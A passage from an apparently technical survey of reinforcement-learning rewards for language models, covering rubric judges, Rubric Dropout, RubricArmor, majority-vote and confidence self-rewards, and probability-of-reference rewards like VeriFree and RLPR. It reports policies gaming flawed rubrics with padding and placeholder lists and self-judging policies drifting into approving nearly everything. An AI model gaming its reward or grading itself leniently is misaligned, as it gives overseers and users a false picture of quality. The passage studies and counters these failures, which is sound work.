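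Better judges misread the rubric less, but even a perfect judge would apply only the criteria in the rubric. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A still better judge might reduce it further, so misreading looks like an obstacle that better models could overcome. Omission is harder to remove because a rubric can list everything an answer should include, but not every way it can go wrong.

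### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a flawed rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each model on prompts from other benchmarks and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. They used Claude only for these tests because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

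With ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy followed the over-optimisation curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reward models. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

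At each training step, Rubric Dropout leaves out a random subset of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. It scores all 16 rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

A calculation shows why this might help. Suppose two answers lead their group by 4 points on the full rubric. One leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead disappears half the time, and the second's only one time in 16. Success on a single criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

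The table gives the stronger judge's scores. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
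| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than training with dropout to the end. But finding the peak requires regular checks by a better judge, so dropout is most useful where developers can't run those checks. Removing 60% of the criteria, which the team tried only in medicine, gave slightly worse results than removing none, probably because too few remained to cover the task.

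Dropout also works poorly when several criteria measure nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear headings, dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole. This beat independent dropout in both fields and at every model size.

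Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks, whichever version is used. The experiment would probably not reveal such gaps, because the stronger judge also graded with rubrics, and those rubrics may have left out some of the same things.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, address omissions directly. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for loopholes before any policy trains on the rubric:

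1. A language model writes a deliberately bad answer that should meet every criterion.
2. The judge that will later supply the rewards grades it, and a separate quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. If the bad answer gets full marks, another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

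The cycle runs up to seven times. In one example, the rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also requires the correct location. The method tightens vague criteria too, which should make the judge less likely to misread an answer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, and the repaired ones ranked 77.1%. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7. Most of the gain depended on the bad answers, because asking a model just to describe possible defects raised accuracy to only 71.7%.

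The experiments with reward models showed that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to training, so the more important test is how the trained policies performed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 general chat requests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with the unrepaired rubrics and to 24.3% with the repaired ones. The difference was small for Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, which scored 41.7% with the unrepaired rubrics and 42.4% with the repaired ones. The correction for length matters because Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had encouraged padding.

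These results do not show how the repaired rubrics hold up in medicine or in longer training. The evaluation doesn't report a stronger judge's scores during a run, so it can't show whether quality eventually peaks and falls. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards and GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, so the two may share biases because they come from the same model family. The method repairs only the loopholes its attacker finds in seven rounds, while a policy tries many thousands of answers and keeps changing. For that reason, some other methods revise the rubric during training.

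### Feedback on where the answer fails

Even an accurate rubric score applies to the whole answer, so GRPO treats a wrong sentence the same as the rest. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to direct the update to the faulty part when training a model to write small interactive web applications.

The reward is 0 for an application with an invalid format or broken source code, and 0.1 for one that would fail when it runs. Any other application gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on which functional criteria it violates and how badly. A language model also identifies the code probably responsible for each violation. If the application scored below its group's average, the update penalizes that code three times as heavily as unrelated code. If it scored above average, that code gets slightly less credit than the rest.

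The resulting model passed 41.25% of tests on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications, up from 26.85% before reinforcement learning. That gain comes from the whole system, including the staged reward. The method also has an advantage in code that it would lack in medicine, because the fault behind a button that does nothing is usually in a few lines, while a misleading answer may have no single faulty sentence.

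Better targeting also doesn't make the judgments more accurate. Jin and colleagues' system infers an application's behaviour from its source code, so it can still misjudge what the application does. A wrong diagnosis would then make training discourage working code three times as strongly. The system also can't diagnose a failure to meet a requirement that the rubric leaves out.

### How far to trust the stronger judge

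Most of this evidence relies on a stronger language model to identify when a weaker one is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They scored agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails and is 100 for a perfect match. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous verdicts scored no higher. Human graders agree with each other about as well on such tasks, so some of the mismatch may come from the experts.

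GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The experts' labels therefore give little reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree, and some of the new credits the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been correct.

Yang, Guo and colleagues had no expert labels, so they relied on the shape of the curves. If the stronger judge were always too harsh by the same amount, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall while the training judge's scores rose. Errors that changed with the policy's style could produce such a fall, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because late in ordinary training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer reached the length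 limit.

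## Models that reward themselves by majority vote, confidence or self-judgment

Nearly all the rewards described so far need something from outside the policy, such as a reference answer, an expert or a stronger model to act as judge. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a judge, so some methods calculate the reward from the policy's own outputs.

### Three signals

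The simplest signal is agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the policy attempt each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as the reference answer. The reward for an attempt with answer *a*ᵢ is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \text{the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on a test's questions before it takes the test, without seeing the correct answers.

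Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the policy gives to each possible next token. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several of them. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution *U*, in which every token is equally likely, and averages this over the text:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

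Here π is the policy, |*y*| is the length of the text in tokens and *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An entropy reward instead penalises uncertainty directly:

$$r(x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 50%, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 0.69. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, self-certainty rises to 0.51 and entropy falls to 0.33, so a reward for high self-certainty and a reward for low entropy both increase. Neither formula depends on whether the text is correct.

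In self-judgment, the policy grades its own work. This is usually called self-rewarding, after *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist, a rubric whose criteria all count equally, and has the policy judge its own responses against it.

### A vote that picks the wrong answer

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15. In eight attempts, the model answers 12 five times and 15 three times, so 12 wins the majority vote. Attempts that match the vote get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Subtracting the mean reward (0.625) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.484) gives an advantage of +0.77 to each attempt that answered 12 and −1.29 to each that answered 15. A verifier would have given them −0.77 and +1.29, so the vote exactly reverses the update for this question.

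Majority voting gives the three attempts that agree on 15 no more reward than it would give three unrelated wrong answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this because the spread of answers can contain information that the winning answer alone does not.

The update makes 12 more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided. He and colleagues work out what happens when each round of training goes all the way to its optimum, with a drift penalty of strength β. If *p* is the current probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

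$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. If the factor is 2, the probability of answering 12 rises from 62.5% to 76.9%, 87.0%, 93.0% and 96.4% over four rounds. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the initial majority answer if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. Once all eight attempts give 12, every advantage is zero, so the question no longer contributes anything that could correct the mistake.

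Chance can change the result of a vote. If the policy answers 12 with a probability of 62.5% and 15 otherwise, 15 will win a majority in about 14% of fresh sets of eight attempts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this sampling error from cases where the policy's most common answer is wrong. Taking 64 attempts reduces the sampling error, but 12 is the wrong answer here, so the larger sample would only make the vote more likely to choose it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round, and corrects the vote with checks from an external tool.

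### Better results than the original vote

TTRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 46.7% to 83.4%. Before this training, a majority vote among 64 of the model's attempts was right on only 66.4% of the problems. Reinforcing those initial majority answers alone could not have raised accuracy above 66.4%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, but on GPQA-Diamond's science questions it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

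Some of these gains may have little to do with the votes, since this model also improves with random rewards. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence that the votes help. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 30.8% to 34.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compiles results from earlier papers that trained the same model with and without reference answers. Voting recovered 55% to 100% of the gain from reference answers, excluding TTRL, which had the advantage of training on the test questions. Self-certainty recovered 76% to 111%. All these results are for mathematics.

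### When training collapses

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on reference answers. At first, the model trained on votes matched or beat the other. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. The team varied four training settings across five self-generated rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

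The form of the collapse depends on the reward. One of the five rewards was the probability of the whole text, which is a product of token probabilities. Every extra token makes this product smaller, so the policy learned to write very short answers. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models trained with voting and self-certainty rewards degraded more gradually.

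Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested voting and self-certainty on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using 1,024 training problems, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). The last three rows of the table show their results, and the other rows show results from He and colleagues. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those a reference answer would give.

| Model | Training problems | Reward | Result |
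|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17,000 in mathematics | Vote | Early gains, then collapse |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 in mathematics | Vote | Stable for all 600 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17,000 in mathematics | Vote | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17,000 in mathematics | Vote | Reward accuracy stayed above 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17,000 in mathematics | Vote | Collapse by step 40 |
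| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 17,000 in mathematics | Vote | Early gains, then collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics or science | Vote | Improvement |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Vote | Early gains, then collapse after 500 steps |
| All models tested | All fields tested | Self-certainty | Collapse |

The models that held up had already been trained extensively in mathematical reasoning. Rahman and colleagues tested whether this training was the reason. They trained Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full working. The model then improved when it rewarded itself by majority vote, but it did not when the fine-tuning examples showed only final solutions.

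He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a test of how promising a model is. Across seven models, those that trained longer on majority-vote rewards before collapsing gained more from ordinary RLVR. The test requires reference answers because they define collapse by reward accuracy, although they say it needs none.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents direct evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse. Three Qwen3 models improved at mathematics and then dropped sharply in accuracy, and their votes became less accurate before the drop. When the team excluded the problems with wrong votes from training, performance stayed stable.

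Small training sets are an exception. He et al. trained a policy on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. The policy became more confident in its wrong answers, but its scores on two mathematics competitions still improved. He et al. suggest that the policy memorises answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, a policy trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from its starting point as one trained on 32. Small training sets may also explain why TTRL worked so well, since its largest was the 500 problems of MATH-500.

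### Why wrong votes can still teach

Wilson and colleagues explain how a policy can learn from votes that are often wrong. GRPO adds up the weight updates from many problems, 256 in their runs, and applies the total to the same weights. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does serious damage only if wrong votes on other problems push the weights in the same direction.

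They split the update from voting into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

*G*_true is the update that reference answers would give. The number *s* is the fraction of it that voting fails to deliver, which mainly affects the size of the step. *E*⊥ is at right angles to the true update and changes its direction. If a wrong vote's contribution to *E*⊥ is about as large as a typical problem's contribution to *G*_true, the relative size of the misdirection is

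$$R = \frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{true}}\|} = \sqrt{\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\,\rho_g}}$$

for a batch of *B* problems, of which a fraction ε have wrong votes. The two ρ terms measure how closely the contributions of different problems align, with ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the true updates.

Suppose half the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors have no common direction, *R* is 0.29 with 256 problems and 0.10 with 2,560, because the errors cancel more in a larger batch. If the error rate is the same but the errors are as aligned as the true updates, *R* is 0.54 with 256 problems and can't fall below 0.5, however large the batch.

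Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment ρ_g in Qwen3-4B-Base before training of 0.022 on problems where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The alignment of the errors was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the average direction of the voting update matched that of the true update to within measurement error.

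They then corrupted correct labels on purpose. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels left the average direction of the update intact. But when they marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, flipping 20% of the labels reduced the cosine between the corrupted and true updates to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping about 30% this way reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

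A wrong majority vote rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the error is patterned within a problem. But the errors differ from one problem to the next, so their effects on the model's shared weights mostly cancel.

The cancellation requires many varied problems in each batch, errors that do not come from a common misconception, and votes from the current policy. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues tried votes from a frozen copy of the original model instead. These were almost as accurate as the current policy's votes but produced 63% of the true update, compared with 98%.

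Even with these conditions met, rewards from voting improved accuracy less than rewards from a verifier with reference answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single attempts on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 points with reference answers. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with reference answers. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap at step 10, which suggests that something other than misdirection within each batch caused it.

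These runs lasted only 26 steps, so they don't contradict the collapses that others saw after hundreds. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues compared, the errors accumulated slightly faster than if their directions had been random, so a small common component could build up over a long run. The researchers expect revisiting the same problems to make this worse, which is hard to reconcile with the stability of He and colleagues' run on 32 problems. That run may have stayed stable because the policy soon answered those problems unanimously, after which they produced no further updates.

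### What carries over to open-ended work

Majority voting needs a program that can extract an answer from each attempt and tell whether two answers are the same. If a model writes eight short stories, they will all be different, so each gets one vote and the winner is arbitrary. Some methods group answers by meaning instead of exact wording, but the largest group of stories might just be the one with the most conventional plot.

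Confidence rewards and self-judgment work on any text, but their errors are more likely to have a common direction, because a confidence reward favours predictable wording on every prompt. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the self-certainty update and the true one, after correcting for length, and found 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 for two instruction-tuned Llama models. Brevity and repetition would ruin a story, but both these measurements and the collapses into brevity and repetition come from mathematics, so they don't show how confidence rewards would affect prose.

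More evidence exists for self-judgment. Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a list of forbidden words. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. This is a step towards open-ended work, since many responses can satisfy a prompt, but the test does not measure writing quality. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists for every run in the table except the one with the rule-based program.

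| Who or what checked the responses | IFEval score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% | 0 |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| A fixed copy of the original policy | 73.8% | 200 |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 500 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 500 |
| A rule-based program | 88.9% | 500 |

Without safeguards, the policy could raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving worse ones, and both changes affect the same weights. Dash and colleagues call it "always-yes collapse" when the policy ends up approving almost everything. The safeguards were repeated verdicts on each requirement, training on labelled examples of correct and incorrect verdicts, and a penalty for approving parts of failed responses. Some of the labels came from outside the policy, so this version was not purely self-taught.

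The fixed copy could not become more lenient, but the policy learned nothing useful from it either. Ye and Benton likewise found little improvement on short stories when an untrained copy of the policy did the grading. They found more improvement on research plans, so self-judgment can be somewhat useful for open-ended work. Its usefulness may depend on whether the model is better at recognising good work than at producing it.

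He and colleagues tested self-judgment on the Countdown game, in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B that checked its own solutions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another. Few open-ended tasks are this much easier to check than to do.

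### Sharpening or new information

Self-generated rewards mostly reinforce the answers a model already prefers. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was correct.

Sharpening on some problems also affects the model's answers to others. Of 66 hard problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on votes for other problems. Resampling alone would have changed about five (7%). The training added no new facts to the model, but methods that it used successfully on some problems apparently became more common on others. This explains how TTRL could outperform its initial votes without learning anything from outside.

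A little outside information can correct errors that sharpening would otherwise reinforce. Wang, Lu and colleagues obtained correct answers for 20% of the training problems and used votes for some of the rest. They chose which problems to label by estimating how much the correct answer would change the advantages. In the example above, where 12 beats 15 by five votes to three, the correct answer, 15, reverses every advantage. If no attempt had answered 15, the label would only have set every advantage to zero, so a label is more useful when the right answer has appeared but lost the vote. This selective labelling performed better than TTRL and came much closer to the results of training with every correct answer. For open-ended work, the equivalent would be to have an expert judge the responses that the policy is most likely to misjudge.

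## Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

For many questions outside mathematics, a textbook, an exam or an expert has supplied a good answer, but comparing a free-form attempt with it is difficult. A rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and a language-model judge may accept wrong ones. Several methods from 2025 avoid the comparison. They let the policy reason about the question, then reward the reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer. Unlike a confidence reward, this reward depends on an answer that is known to be good.

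### Why this can replace an exact-match check

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues first released it in May 2025. It scores an attempt as follows:

1. The policy writes its reasoning and stops where its answer would begin.
2. The training program inserts the reference answer at that point.
3. The program runs the whole text through the policy once and reads off the probability of each token in the reference answer, given everything before it.
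4. The product of these probabilities is the reward.

This is cheap, because the policy generates no text in step 3 and no separate verifier model takes up memory.

If only one string counts as correct, the expected reward is the same as with an exact-match verifier. Let *x* be the question, *z* the reasoning, *y* the policy's answer and *y*\* the reference answer. The verifier gives 1 if *y* = *y*\* and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, its average reward over all the answers that the policy might write is

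$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

because every term except one is zero. The right-hand side is VeriFree's reward. Averaging over the reasoning gives the same training objective for both methods:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

VeriFree's reward is also less noisy than a verifier's. Suppose the policy is equally likely to produce two lines of reasoning, one that makes the reference answer 80% probable and one that makes it 30% probable. VeriFree always gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.3, while a verifier gives 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy then writes. Both rewards average 0.55, but the variance is 0.0625 for VeriFree and 0.2475 for the verifier. The extra 0.185 comes from the random choice of answer.

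Zhou and colleagues prove that the same holds for the update to the policy's weights. VeriFree's estimate of the update has the same average as the verifier's and never has a higher variance. The average is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The term with π(*z* | *x*) makes useful reasoning more probable, and the other term makes the reference answer more probable after that reasoning. Both terms are weighted by π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*), so reasoning that leads to a different answer has little effect.

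VeriFree can also learn from a question on which every attempt would fail. A verifier would score eight wrong attempts zero, but the reasoning in one might give the reference answer a probability of 3%, while the reasoning in each of the others gives it 0.1%. The resulting update is weak because VeriFree compares attempts using RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

Because the method doesn't score the answer the policy would have written, the policy can't increase its reward by making a wrong answer persuasive. The method's weakness is that it assumes only one string is correct. If the reference is 8/5, reasoning that leads the policy to write 1.6 gets very little reward. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as trading the false positives of model verifiers for the false negatives of exact match. In mathematics, false negatives usually did less damage than false positives.

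### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many fields. They kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained to decide whether an answer matches the reference. The table shows accuracy on two large multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and the harder SuperGPQA.

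| Model | MMLU-Pro: before | With verifier | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: before | With verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree, which uses no verifier, performed as well as training with one. An 8B model trained without mathematics questions also improved at mathematics, so some reasoning skill carried over from other fields. But both tests are multiple choice, so they don't show whether the models write better free-form answers.

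Two further experiments relaxed the restriction to short, unique answers. Adding equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics problems improved results only slightly. This is weak evidence about open-ended work, because different ways of writing a number are far more alike than two good essays. In the second experiment, training the 4B model on a dataset that included longer reference answers gave 63.2% on MMLU-Pro and 34.5% on SuperGPQA, close to the original results.

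### Averaging the token probabilities

One unlikely token can sharply lower a product of token probabilities, and so can a long reference. Suppose the reference has five tokens and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, because it put most of the probability for the third position on a synonym. The product is 0.007, compared with 0.59 if the third token had also been at 0.9. The mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.72. For 100 tokens at 0.9 each, the product is about 0.00003 and the mean is still 0.9.

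Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, therefore use the mean as the reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{t} \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

Here |*y*\*| is the number of tokens in the reference. The mean is no longer the probability of the whole answer, so VeriFree's proof of equivalence to exact match does not apply. The mean also does not distinguish an improbable token that is harmless from one that changes the meaning. If the reference is "It does not reduce mortality" and the reasoning concludes that the treatment does reduce mortality, the policy may assign a low probability only to "not". The reward is then about as high as for reasoning that led the policy to expect a synonym of a word in the reference. Reasoning with the right conclusion would usually still score higher than either, which is what matters when training compares rollouts within a group.

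RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtracted score is the same for every rollout on a question, so a group-relative advantage would cancel it. Any benefit presumably comes from the clipping, which gives zero reward to any reasoning that makes the reference answer less probable. RLPR also drops questions on which the rewards barely vary.

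Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and tested it on four general benchmarks and three mathematical ones.

| Reward | Average on general benchmarks | Average on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| VeriFree | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| Rule-based verifier | 54.7% | 52.6% |
| Model verifier | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| RLPR | 56.1% | 53.6% |

RLPR's lead over the rule-based verifier on the general benchmarks was also 1.4 points for a small Gemma model from Google, and about 4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole reference cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, which is below the untrained model's 41.4%.

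The comparison with VeriFree is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree, using VeriFree's own prompt, on a model its developers had not used. Gupta and Joshi also warn that a method's results differ between papers that use different graders for the final tests.

### Agreement with human labels

To check the reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each question as right or wrong, and kept 50 general and 50 mathematical questions with both right and wrong responses. They then measured how well each reward separated the two using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random rewards would give an AUC of 0.5.

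On the general questions, the rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and the model verifier 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi report about 0.90 for RLPR. On mathematics, the rule-based verifier scored 0.95 and the model verifier 0.92, and RLPR was at least 2% better than the model verifier. Even a model with half a billion parameters gave probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones better than the trained verifier did. The reward also had almost no correlation with response length, unlike the rubric rewards that encouraged padding in medicine.

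For a verifier that only passes or fails answers, the AUC equals one half plus half the gap between its pass rates for right and wrong answers. The rule-based verifier's AUC of 0.61 therefore means a gap of only 0.22. Although RLPR's reward agreed with people much better, training with the rule-based verifier came within 1.4 points of RLPR on the general benchmarks. This fits the evidence from mathematics that a policy can learn from a weak signal if the verifier's errors are mostly false negatives.

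### A lower bound for long proofs

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* extends the idea to longer references with a method called JEPO. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) starts from the logarithm of the probability that VeriFree maximises, and trains on a lower bound given by Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

For the two lines of reasoning that make the reference 80% and 30% probable, the left side is −0.60 and the right side is −0.71. The left side is never lower than the right, so raising the right side raises the minimum for the left. Using several lines of reasoning at once, and taking the logarithm of the reference's average probability across them, tightens the bound.

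The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, so a long reference no longer produces a reward close to zero. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give a reward of −10.5. But an unexpected synonym still lowers the reward a lot, because a token with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6, while one with probability 0.9 contributes only −0.1.

JEPO was competitive with ordinary RLVR on questions with checkable answers, and it did better than both RLVR and fine-tuning on the references when a program could check the data only partly or not at all. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* also found that writing out reasoning first was useful for long-form proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. But JEPO measures how well the policy predicts a known proof, not whether a different proof by the policy is valid.

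JEPO was less reliable when Zhou and colleagues tried it. On their 61,000 general questions, the policy's reasoning shrank until it output almost nothing but the answer, and the model performed worse than before training. On a cleaner set of mathematics problems, JEPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.4% to 83.0%, compared with 84.6% for VeriFree and 83.8% for a rule-based verifier.

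They suspect noisy data and the way JEPO trains the answer. VeriFree weights the answer's part of the update by the probability of the reference answer, while JEPO always gives it full weight. If the reasoning arrives at 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, JEPO still trains the policy to write 6 after that reasoning. This may train the policy to ignore its reasoning when it writes the answer.

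### When many answers are good

In open-ended work, a reference is only one of many good answers. The total probability of all of them is what matters, but the reward measures only the probability of the reference. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to a good answer 90% of the time, with an equal chance of each of ten good answers, including the reference. Another leads to the reference 30% of the time and to a bad answer otherwise. VeriFree would give them rewards of 0.09 and 0.30, so training would favour the worse reasoning.

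Averaging over tokens reduces this problem but does not remove it. Gupta and Joshi report that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. In mathematics, a policy could avoid false negatives by writing correct answers in a form that the checker accepted, but with an essay it would have to imitate the reference.

Long references also weaken the signal. When the program scores the third paragraph of a reference essay, the policy has the first two as context, so it can predict much of the third regardless of its reasoning. Suppose only 20 tokens in a 500-token reference depend on the reasoning. Raising their probability from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the mean token probability by only 0.024. The tone of the reasoning could have the same effect by raising the probability of the other 480 tokens by an average of 0.025.

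The main results for VeriFree and RLPR provide little evidence about such cases. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods had been tested only on datasets with short answers of nearly ten words.

### Checking for key points instead

Jiang and colleagues extract a series of small checks, which they call a reward chain, from each reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the points that an answer must cover and picks keywords of one or two words for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. During training, a program finds these keywords in the policy's answer and compares their order with the order in the reference. The score for a key point is

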